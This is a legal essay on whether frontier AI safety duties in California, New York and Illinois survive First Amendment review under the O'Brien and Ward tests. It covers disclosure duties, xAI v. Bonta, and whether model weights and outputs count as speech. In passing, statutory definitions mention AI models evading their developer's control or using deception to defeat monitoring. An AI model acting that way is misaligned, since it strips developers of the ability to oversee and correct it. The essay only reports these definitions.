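# Frontier AI safety duties and the O'Brien test under the First Amendment

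## The O'Brien and Ward tests

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the prohibition to the states. Courts still uphold many laws that limit expression. A city may cap the noise of a concert, and a fire marshal may empty an overcrowded theatre in the middle of a play. When a law aims at something other than expression but limits expression incidentally, American courts judge it by an intermediate standard that the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), about a burned draft card, and *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), about the volume of concerts in Central Park.

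That standard now matters for artificial intelligence because several states have passed safety laws for frontier models, and Congress is considering such laws too. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more computing power than a statutory threshold, usually 10^26 operations. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can run it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward. The new laws require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and in some cases hold back a release. If building or releasing a model counts as expression, these duties burden it, and whether they are constitutional depends largely on how strictly a court reviews them.

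### Levels of review

Courts apply one of three standards of review. Rational-basis review, which the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) describes as the minimum standard, applies to laws that restrict no speech, or only unprotected speech such as obscenity. Such a law stands if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech incidentally and to most rules on advertising. It requires the government to show an important interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. Strict scrutiny applies to most laws that single out speech for its topic or viewpoint. It requires the government to show a compelling interest and to have chosen the least restrictive means of serving it.

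The level of scrutiny a court chooses often decides the case. Three courts applied three different levels to a 2023 Texas statute that requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. A federal district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. It accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in keeping children away from pornography, but thought the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that strict scrutiny would endanger even the age checks that shops have long made in person, while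 rational-basis review would ignore the burden on adults, who have a right to see the material. Justice Elena Kagan thought strict scrutiny plainly applied, since the law burdens adults' access to protected speech because of its content (dissent quoted in Howe (2025), *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

The district court's ruling is the one that should worry the drafters of a safety law. The court accepted that Texas's aim was important but ruled against the state because it could think of a less restrictive rule. A state could likewise persuade a court that preventing AI catastrophes is important and still fail strict scrutiny because of the means it chose.

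A legislature also cannot secure the milder standard by describing its law as a regulation of conduct. Colorado tried this when a licensed counsellor challenged its ban on "conversion therapy" for young people because her practice consisted of talking. The state argued that it was regulating professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court disagreed, 8–1, in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). According to the law firm Haynes Boone, in *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026), the justices found that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech by content and viewpoint. They sent the case back to the lower courts for strict scrutiny. SCOTUSblog saw a strong hint from the Court that the ban would fail.

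### The draft card

On the morning of 31 March 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration certificates on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. Members of the crowd attacked them, and an FBI agent took O'Brien inside for his safety. O'Brien told agents that he had burned his certificate because of his beliefs, knowing that this broke federal law. He represented himself at trial and told the jury he wanted others to reconsider their positions on the draft and the armed forces. The court convicted him and, under a statute on young offenders, sentenced him to up to six years in the custody of the Attorney General.

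Since 1948 federal law had punished anyone who forged or altered a draft certificate, and a regulation required every registrant to carry his own at all times. In 1965 Congress added the crime O'Brien was charged with, extending the statute to anyone who "knowingly destroys, knowingly mutilates" a certificate. The federal appeals court in Boston could find no purpose for the added words, because a man who burned his card already violated the carrying rule. The judges concluded that the amendment must have been directed at people who burned their cards in public, and that it singled out protesters. They held it unconstitutional but let the conviction stand on the theory that O'Brien had at least broken the carrying rule.

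The Supreme Court restored the original judgment by seven votes to one. Justice Thurgood Marshall took no part, and Justice William Douglas dissented on a different question, whether Congress could conscript men without declaring war. Chief Justice Earl Warren, for the majority, rejected the idea that any act becomes speech whenever the person who does it means to express something. He was willing to assume, however, that the burning had enough of a message in it to bring in the First Amendment. Where one course of conduct combines speech and "nonspeech" elements, he wrote, a sufficiently important interest in regulating the nonspeech element can justify incidental limits on expression. Earlier opinions had used half a dozen adjectives for the interest that the government needed, among them compelling, cogent and strong. Warren put four conditions in their place, which lawyers call the four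 prongs of the O'Brien test. A regulation is justified if:

1. it is "within the constitutional power of the Government";
2. it "furthers an important or substantial governmental interest";
3. that interest "is unrelated to the suppression of free expression";
4. the incidental restriction on First Amendment freedoms "is no greater than is essential to the furtherance of that interest".

O'Brien lost on all four prongs. Congress has broad power to raise armies, which includes setting up a registration system. On the second prong, O'Brien argued that a draft card was a notice, which a man could throw away once he had read it. Warren responded by listing the card's continuing uses. A man could show it to prove he had registered, and in a national emergency officials could use it to establish quickly whether he was fit for induction. It bore his Selective Service number and the address of his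 local board, and carried a reminder to report a change of address. Destroying cards also made forgeries harder to trace.

On the third prong, the statute applied equally to a card burned in private and one burned before a crowd. Warren held that O'Brien's conviction rested only on the "noncommunicative impact" of his conduct, which was the loss of the card. He contrasted *Stromberg v. California* (1931), in which the state had punished people for displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organized government, and the message itself was what the state thought harmful. On the fourth prong, Warren saw no narrower way to preserve the cards than a ban on destroying them. He accepted the overlap with the carrying rule because Congress may protect one interest with two offences, and these two reached different people. Someone who burned another man's card, for example, violated the statute but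 not the carrying rule. By the same reasoning, a duty in an AI safety law would not fail merely because existing law already covers some of the same ground.

O'Brien also argued that Congress had passed the amendment to silence protest, and he could point to the Senate committee's report, which complained of "defiant destruction and mutilation of draft cards by dissident persons". The legal scholar Karst, in his encyclopedia entry *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)*, holds that the legislative history made this aim clear. Warren refused to strike down an otherwise valid law for an alleged bad motive. He noted that only three members of Congress had spoken to the amendment's substance, and that the House had passed it by 393 to 1. He reasoned that what moves one legislator to make a speech need not be what moves hundreds of others to vote, and that if the Court voided the law,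 Congress could pass the same words again after a "wiser" speech. He added that the committee reports also expressed a fear that mass burnings would disrupt the draft. He left room to strike down a statute whose "inevitable effect" is to abridge a right, whatever Congress intended.

A weakness of this part of the opinion is that a legislature can quiet its critics if it finds some conduct of theirs to forbid and a practical reason for forbidding it. The remaining safeguard is the test itself. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court described the role of intermediate scrutiny as keeping legislatures from using respectable purposes to disguise the suppression of rights. Under this approach, a sponsor's hostile remark about an AI company, or about the opinions its chatbot offers, would not by itself invalidate a testing requirement. Judges would look at what the requirement does and at the interest that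 the state defends in court.

### The bandshell

Ward concerned a more familiar form of expression. From 1979 to 1986, Rock Against Racism held a yearly programme of speeches and rock music at the Naumberg Bandshell in Central Park, using its own loudspeakers and sound technician. Complaints came from users of the Sheep Meadow, an area facing the bandshell that New York City had set aside for quiet recreation, and from residents of apartment houses beyond the park. At the 1984 concert, the group exceeded the volume limits despite repeated warnings, and the city issued two citations. When the power was finally shut off, the audience became abusive. At some other sponsors' events, the equipment was so poor or the technicians so unskilled that listeners could not hear.

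In March 1986 the city adopted a rule that it would supply the sound equipment and an independent technician for every performance. It had considered a fixed decibel limit but dropped the idea because the effect of a given level on listeners changes with air temperature, foliage and the size of the audience. Rock Against Racism sued. After five days of testimony a district judge upheld the rule. The appeals court reversed, relying on the fourth prong of O'Brien. It thought the city had to use the least intrusive means of controlling volume, and that it could instead order the group's technician to stay under a limit, install a volume-limiting device or, as a last resort, cut off the sound.

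Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Supreme Court, began from the settled rule that the government may impose reasonable restrictions on the time, place or manner of protected speech, even in a public park. Such a restriction must be justified "without reference to the content of the regulated speech", be "narrowly tailored to serve a significant governmental interest", and "leave open ample alternative channels for communication of the information".

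The sound rule met the first requirement because a wish for quiet in the Sheep Meadow has nothing to do with what a band sings. Kennedy wrote that "the government's purpose is the controlling consideration", which seems to conflict with Warren's refusal to look into motives. The two statements can be reconciled if "purpose" means the government's justification for the rule rather than the private motives of the people who voted for it. The city also cited an interest in sound quality, which was riskier because an official who judges the sound could start judging the music. Kennedy accepted this interest only because the city had disclaimed any intent to do that and had told its technician to defer to the performers on the mix.

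The Court corrected the appeals court on the second requirement. A restriction of this kind is narrowly tailored if it promotes a substantial interest that the government would achieve "less effectively" without it, and if it does not "burden substantially more speech than is necessary". It need not be the least restrictive means, so judges may not strike it down simply because they can imagine a milder alternative that would do well enough. They must also judge the rule against the whole problem it addresses. No one had complained that Rock Against Racism was too quiet, but the city's concern about feeble amplification still counted in favour of the rule because other users of the bandshell had suffered from it. The same reasoning would apply to a developer with an excellent safety record that argued that a testing duty does no good in its own case.

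The third requirement was easily met because the concerts went on and only their volume changed. Kennedy held that a somewhat smaller audience within earshot did not matter without a showing that the remaining means of communication were inadequate.

Marshall, joined by two colleagues, dissented, writing that the majority had replaced "constitutional scrutiny with mandatory deference". He recalled *Schneider v. State* (1939), in which the Court struck down a ban on handing out leaflets in the street. The ban was the most effective way to prevent litter, but a town could instead punish the people who dropped the paper. Marshall warned that under the new rule a city could defend such a ban again, because litter would be worse without it. Kennedy's second condition answers part of this objection, since a ban on all leaflets burdens a great deal of speech that produces no litter. The Court has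 worked out in later cases how much force the condition has.

### How far the two tests differ

Kennedy could use *Ward* to correct a reading of *O'Brien* because the Supreme Court had already compared the two tests in *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984). In 1982 the National Park Service allowed a group that campaigned for the homeless to put up two symbolic tent cities in winter, with 20 tents in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, and 40 on the National Mall. It refused to let the demonstrators sleep in them because its regulations forbade camping in those parks. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, assumed that sleeping could be expressive here but upheld the refusal. He held that the ban was a reasonable limit on the manner of a demonstration and that it also met *O'Brien*'s four conditions, since the government's interest in intact parks was unrelated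 to anyone's message.

White wrote in Clark that the O'Brien standard is "little, if any, different" from the one for time, place or manner restrictions. He reasoned in a footnote that, since those restrictions are valid even though they limit speech directly, it would be odd to hold the government to a higher standard when it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. The two dissenters, who would have let the demonstrators sleep, agreed that the tests do not differ substantially. In Ward, Kennedy could therefore read O'Brien's words "no greater than is essential" in light of Clark, and they do not require the least restrictive means.

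The tests still differ in their wording because O'Brien, unlike Ward, has no separate prong on alternative channels. A court that applies only O'Brien's four conditions never has to ask whether the speaker can still reach an audience. The formula that the Court used in *Paxton* also lacks this prong, requiring only an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a burden not substantially greater than that interest requires. O'Brien's prong on constitutional power has no counterpart in Ward, but every law must be within the power of the government that makes it.

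Justice John Marshall Harlan joined the Court's 1968 opinion in O'Brien but added a short concurrence to explain how he understood it. He thought that in rare cases a law might satisfy all four conditions and yet in practice entirely prevent a speaker "from reaching a significant audience with whom he could not otherwise lawfully communicate". A First Amendment claim would then remain open. O'Brien had no such claim because he could have made his point in many other ways. No other justice joined the concurrence, so it would not bind a court if a developer relied on it to challenge a rule that kept a model from the public. The developer would have a stronger argument if the court treated the rule as a limit on the manner of expression, because Ward requires such limits to leave other channels of communication open.

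### The order of questions for a safety duty

Like other introductions to the subject, the ACLU's *First Amendment 101* (2026) lists three questions that courts ask in order: whether the government is regulating speech, what kind of speech it is, and on what basis the government regulates it. A court reviewing a frontier AI law would probably ask them about each duty separately, because a rule about testing and a rule about release burden a developer in different ways.

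1. Does the duty burden expression at all? The developer has to show that it does; in Clark the Supreme Court put that task on the person who claims the protection. If training or releasing a model is ordinary conduct, rational-basis review applies and the duty will almost certainly stand.
2. Is the expression protected? A duty that reached only unprotected speech would also get rational-basis review.
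3. Does the duty depend on what the expression conveys? If it does, the court will normally apply strict scrutiny.
4. If it does not, does the duty pass intermediate scrutiny? The burden now lies with the government, which must show that it has the power to impose the duty, that the duty serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and that it does not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. If the court treats the duty as a time, place or manner rule, the developer must also have adequate other ways to communicate.
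5. Does the duty stop expression before it happens? A rule that makes a release wait for an agency's consent may be a prior restraint, a kind of order that courts distrust for reasons of its own, and the O'Brien conditions do not dispose of that objection. Marshall and his fellow dissenters thought that even New York's control of the mixing board was a prior restraint.

Judges can apply intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the regulated conduct is expressive. Warren assumed that burning a draft card could be expression, White assumed the same of sleeping in a park, and each then upheld the rule before him. A court that thinks a safety duty passes intermediate scrutiny could likewise assume, without deciding, that a model release is speech. To strike the duty down under the First Amendment, however, a court must first hold that it burdens speech.

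## What the safety laws require, and which duties the test reaches

Which of those questions a court reaches depends on what a law requires a developer to do. Most of the examples come from three enacted state laws and one vetoed bill. The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The vetoed bill is still worth reading closely because it contains a shutdown duty and a bar on dangerous releases, and none of the three enacted laws now has either.

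### The vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also covered some fine-tuned models, meaning existing models trained further on additional data, with thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. A state agency was to update the computing thresholds by 2027 and every year after that. The bill set no minimum for the developer's revenue.

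Its duties were meant to prevent a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

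Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy it controlled, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Senior staff were responsible for the protocol, and the developer had to review it every year. The developer also had to publish a copy. It could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, but the Attorney General could ask for the full text.

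The developer had more duties before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not do either if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm. This ban depended on the risk, not on capability alone, so a developer might conclude that its model could help someone build a weapon and still release it lawfully if safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

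The developer would have decided first whether the risk was unreasonable, without needing a state official to approve the release, and the Attorney General could have sued if he disagreed. A court would then have weighed the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. An early version would have gone further by creating a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations, such as the yearly update of the thresholds, but not individual models.

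If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million line, those limits come to about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and an injunction. The bill passed its last vote on 29 August 2024, and the news organisation CalMatters, in *SB 1047* (2024), lists it as failed after the governor vetoed it a month later.

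### The three enacted laws

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

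SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" where SB 1047 used "critical harm". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. As in SB 1047, the definition excludes information that the public can get elsewhere in substantially similar form.

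A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, tests for them, reviews the results before deploying a model, and protects unreleased weights. The statute lets the developer decide what to say on each topic. Because each departure from its own framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, a company that sets its thresholds high and promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a great deal. The California Legislature cut that maximum from $10 million while the bill was pending. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

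The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed them on 27 March 2026 to align the act with SB 53, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removes the ban on deploying such models. It repeals the original article and substitutes a text that follows California's almost word for word.

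New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Such incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury, and cases where a model uses deception to defeat its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add further reporting requirements by regulation.

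Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first in the country to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The audit tests whether the company followed its own plan and published what it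 had to. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe and cannot stop a release.

The Illinois framework duty also starts in 2028. The law's definitions and thresholds match California's, and its penalties match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the developers they cover operate nationwide.

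### Five kinds of duty

The table sorts the duties by what the developer has to do, and it shows who decides whether the developer has done it.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Law or bill | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duty | Assess a model for dangerous capabilities | SB 1047, directly; SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, through the developer's own framework | The developer chooses the tests; the Attorney General can sue |
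| Protocol duty | Write, adopt and follow a safety plan | SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 (from 2028) | The developer writes the plan; the Attorney General can sue over departures from it; outside auditors report under SB 1047 and SB 315 |
| Shutdown duty | Be able to stop training and to stop running the copies it controls | SB 1047 | The developer sets the conditions for a shutdown in its protocol; the Attorney General can sue |
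| Release bar | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047; the RAISE Act as first signed | The developer first, then a court if the Attorney General sues |
| Government review | Wait for an agency's examination or consent before release | None of the four; bills in Congress | The agency |

Unlike SB 1047, which stated a testing duty in a single sentence, SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it do not explicitly require a developer to test a model. They require the developer to have a framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities, to comply with that framework, and to publish a summary of the assessments and their results. A developer would find it hard to do all of this without running any tests, but a state would have to combine several clauses to show a court a firm testing requirement.

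New York and Illinois also have a rule that is best understood as business registration, so it does not appear in the table. From 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the agency's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people. Neither statute provides for an agency to examine a model or to reject a statement because of what a model can do, and the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessment. However, both agencies may prescribe the contents of the form, and if one began to demand test results and reject filings it found inadequate, developers would need something close to the agency's consent to operate.

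### Duties to act and duties to publish

SB 53's framework clause imposes four duties, which fall under two different parts of First Amendment law. Implementing a plan and complying with it are conduct. A developer that has promised to run a certain test, or to keep its weights on a secured system, must do so regardless of what it wishes to say. If these duties burden expression at all, they do so by slowing or shaping the building of a model, which is the kind of incidental burden for which Chief Justice Warren wrote the O'Brien test. The same is true of the testing and shutdown duties. A release bar also regulates an act, although it stops what a developer would call its speech.

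Publishing a plan is speech, so a law that requires it directly compels a company to say something it might have preferred not to say. The law regulates no separate conduct that would make this burden on speech incidental. Courts judge such duties under the doctrine of compelled speech, which starts from the principle that the government may not dictate speech any more than it may forbid it. In the classic case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a public school could not force children to salute the flag.

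Few warning labels would survive if courts applied that principle strictly to commerce. The Supreme Court therefore adopted a much milder rule for businesses in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's newspaper advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court limited the rule in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) by refusing to apply it to notices about state-funded abortion that California required certain pregnancy clinics to post. The main dispute over a disclosure law is usually whether the *Zauderer* rule covers the required statement.

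The three enacted laws contain a good many duties of this kind:

- a large developer must publish its framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version with a justification for the change;
- every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model, with such details as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses;
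- a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, and a large one must also send in regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models;
- in Illinois, a large developer must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

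These duties do not all carry the same risk in court. A release date is a plain fact, like the weight on a cereal box. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to an agency, and the statutes exempt them from public records laws, so the developer does not have to address the public. The summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge. A company could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) to argue that the size of such a risk is a matter of disputed opinion. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation, because the reports required them to take positions on contested subjects. A state could answer that SB 53 requires only a summary of assessments the developer made under its own framework, and lets it redact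 trade secrets. That answer seems strong for test results but weaker for the duty to justify a change of policy, which requires an argument rather than a fact.

The laws also forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule regulates speech directly, so O'Brien does not govern it either. The government may punish misleading commercial speech, but a company would have more room to object if a state used the clause against an executive's remarks in a public debate about AI policy.

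SB 53 provides that if a court strikes down one provision, the rest remains in force. A court could therefore, in principle, void the duty to publish a framework and leave the duty to follow one. The remaining duty would be difficult to enforce, because SB 53 does not separately require developers to give the state a copy. The Attorney General would have to obtain the framework some other way before he could show that a developer had departed from it. SB 1047 avoided this problem by giving him access to the full protocol on request.

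### xAI v. Bonta

No court has yet ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a frontier safety statute. SB 1047 never became law, and the New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force. The closest case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, enacted in September 2024. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The law applies to models of any size and does not require testing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it.

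The required documentation is fairly general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok learned from one of her drawings might find a dataset's source and collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI maintains that the duty violates its First Amendment rights and endangers its intellectual property, and it told the trial court that consumers do not care about training data. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends the law, comparing the documentation to an ingredient label and noting that developers need not reveal source code or model weights. The comparison holds only if people can use the information as they use a label, so xAI's claim about consumers matters.

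In March 2026 a federal district judge in California, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued because he thought xAI unlikely to win. He found that the company had described its trade secrets too generally to show that the statute would expose any of them. On the First Amendment claim, he reviewed the duty as a regulation of commercial speech and found that it required facts about datasets, not the company's opinions of them. He was not persuaded that a description of a model's training data would be useless to every consumer. He was predicting the outcome from an early record and could still decide differently after a full hearing.

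xAI appealed. Its brief of May 2026 called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in openness toward the public, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That wording resembles O'Brien's second prong, but courts use much the same language for several kinds of intermediate scrutiny, including the one for commercial speech, and the state's choice of words does not turn the case into one about conduct.

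A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Questions at a hearing do not reliably predict the decision, and the court had not published one by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

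If California wins, the transparency reports and published frameworks that SB 53 requires will be easier to defend, at least where they convey facts. The ruling would bind federal trial courts in California, but judges in New York and Illinois, which are in other federal circuits, could decline to follow it. The ruling would not settle whether a state may require a developer to test a model, follow a safety plan or hold back a release, because AB 2013 requires none of those things.

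## Whether building and releasing a model counts as expression

AB 2013 requires a company to publish documents, so the judge in xAI's case could go straight to how much protection those documents deserve. A developer that objects to a testing duty or a bar on release must first show that the law burdens something the First Amendment covers. Coverage means only that a court must apply some First Amendment test to the law, and the developer can still lose under that test.

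Four activities could count as expression: training a model, publishing its weights, offering it to users, and generating answers with it. Safety duties burden these activities differently. A testing duty mostly delays release, a shutdown duty affects training and user access, and a ban on release can stop both publication of the weights and user access.

### When conduct is expressive

The usual test for whether conduct counts as expression comes from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). In May 1970 a college student hung an American flag upside down from his apartment window, with a peace symbol taped to it, to protest the invasion of Cambodia and the killing of students at Kent State. The state convicted him of displaying an altered flag. The Supreme Court reversed because he had meant to convey a "particularized message" and people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it.

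Later cases loosened the test in one respect and tightened it in another. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), about who could march in a St Patrick's Day parade, the Court said that expression need not have a message that can be put into words, since otherwise the First Amendment would not protect Jackson Pollock's paintings. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), about law schools that wanted to restrict military recruiters, the Court confined O'Brien to inherently expressive conduct. The schools' conduct fell short partly because an onlooker would have needed an explanation to see their point.

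### Training a model

The best argument that the First Amendment covers training is that developers act as editors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it decides which posts to rank, label or remove. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, extends this reasoning to AI developers, who choose the training data, set the objectives and decide what a model should refuse. A model trained on slanted text tends to give slanted answers. When Google's image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, the public blamed Google for the choices behind the pictures, and Google changed those choices.

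Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, focus on a different part of the process, the algorithms that train and run a model. They think the First Amendment likely covers these algorithms because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with one another and learn them in graduate courses. They add that a company's proprietary algorithms raise different concerns from an academic's.

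A training run communicates with nobody while it is going on, which is a difficulty for the argument that a developer selecting training documents acts as an editor. A newsfeed shows readers the editor's selection, whereas training converts the selected documents into numbers through a long process of automatic correction. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, points out that the First Amendment protects the inputs of speech less than speech itself. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court let the State Department stop an American from visiting Cuba to inform himself about the country. The editor argument may also be too broad. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are sympathetic to it but observe that companies also influence what they say by hiring, firing and budgeting, and that the First Amendment presumably does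 not protect all of those decisions.

The dispute matters less for the safety laws than it would for a statute that told developers which books to train on or which opinions to train out of a model. SB 53 instead makes a developer follow its own plan for testing a model and securing its weights. Barthold himself accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. A duty to install safeguards, like the one in SB 1047, gives a developer a stronger First Amendment argument, because Barthold counts teaching a model to refuse certain requests as an editorial choice.

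### Publishing the weights

Opponents of SB 1047 said that it restricted speech because code is speech, a claim that dates to 1990s lawsuits over the export of encryption software. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill a prior restraint on the creation of code. The Supreme Court decisions it cited concerned indecent material online and violent video games, and neither decided whether model parameters are speech.

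A developer could make a better argument from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling records of what doctors prescribe, even though nobody composes those records as a message. The Court reasoned that facts are the starting point for much of the speech that matters most. Model weights are also information, and a developer that posts them lets anyone study them.

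*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Lawfare, 2024) applies the Spence test to model weights and concludes that they almost always fail it. Its writers disagreed about the policy merits of SB 1047. The article argues that weights carry no intended message because no human writes the numbers, and that nobody could understand such a message because no human can read them. It notes that leading researchers needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin explaining how a medium-sized model works. Prescription records differ because a buyer can read which drug a doctor ordered.

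Mark and Scher reach the same result by comparing weights with object code, the version of a program that a machine executes and people rarely read. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional parts may be impossible to separate from its expressive ones. *Hurley* does not clearly protect the weights either, because someone who downloads a model sees only numbers until a computer runs it, whereas a visitor to a gallery sees Pollock's painting itself.

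The developer can still argue that the act of releasing a model conveys a message. Publishing a valuable model for free may express a belief in open science, much as O'Brien's message lay in burning his draft card rather than in the card's text, and some audiences would understand that without an explanation. A court that accepted this argument would then apply the O'Brien test, as Chief Justice Warren did. The state would answer that it is concerned with what people can do with the weights, regardless of the developer's views on openness.

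### The answers a model gives

Most of the scholarship concerns a model's answers. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes a split between scholars who would protect these answers, at least through users' rights, and scholars who would not. Volokh and colleagues support the developer's own claim by comparing an AI company to a publisher that founds a newspaper to report events accurately. The AI company selects data and corrects the model with human feedback, much as the publisher hires reporters. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) also argues for coverage, citing the protection that the Supreme Court has long given corporations.

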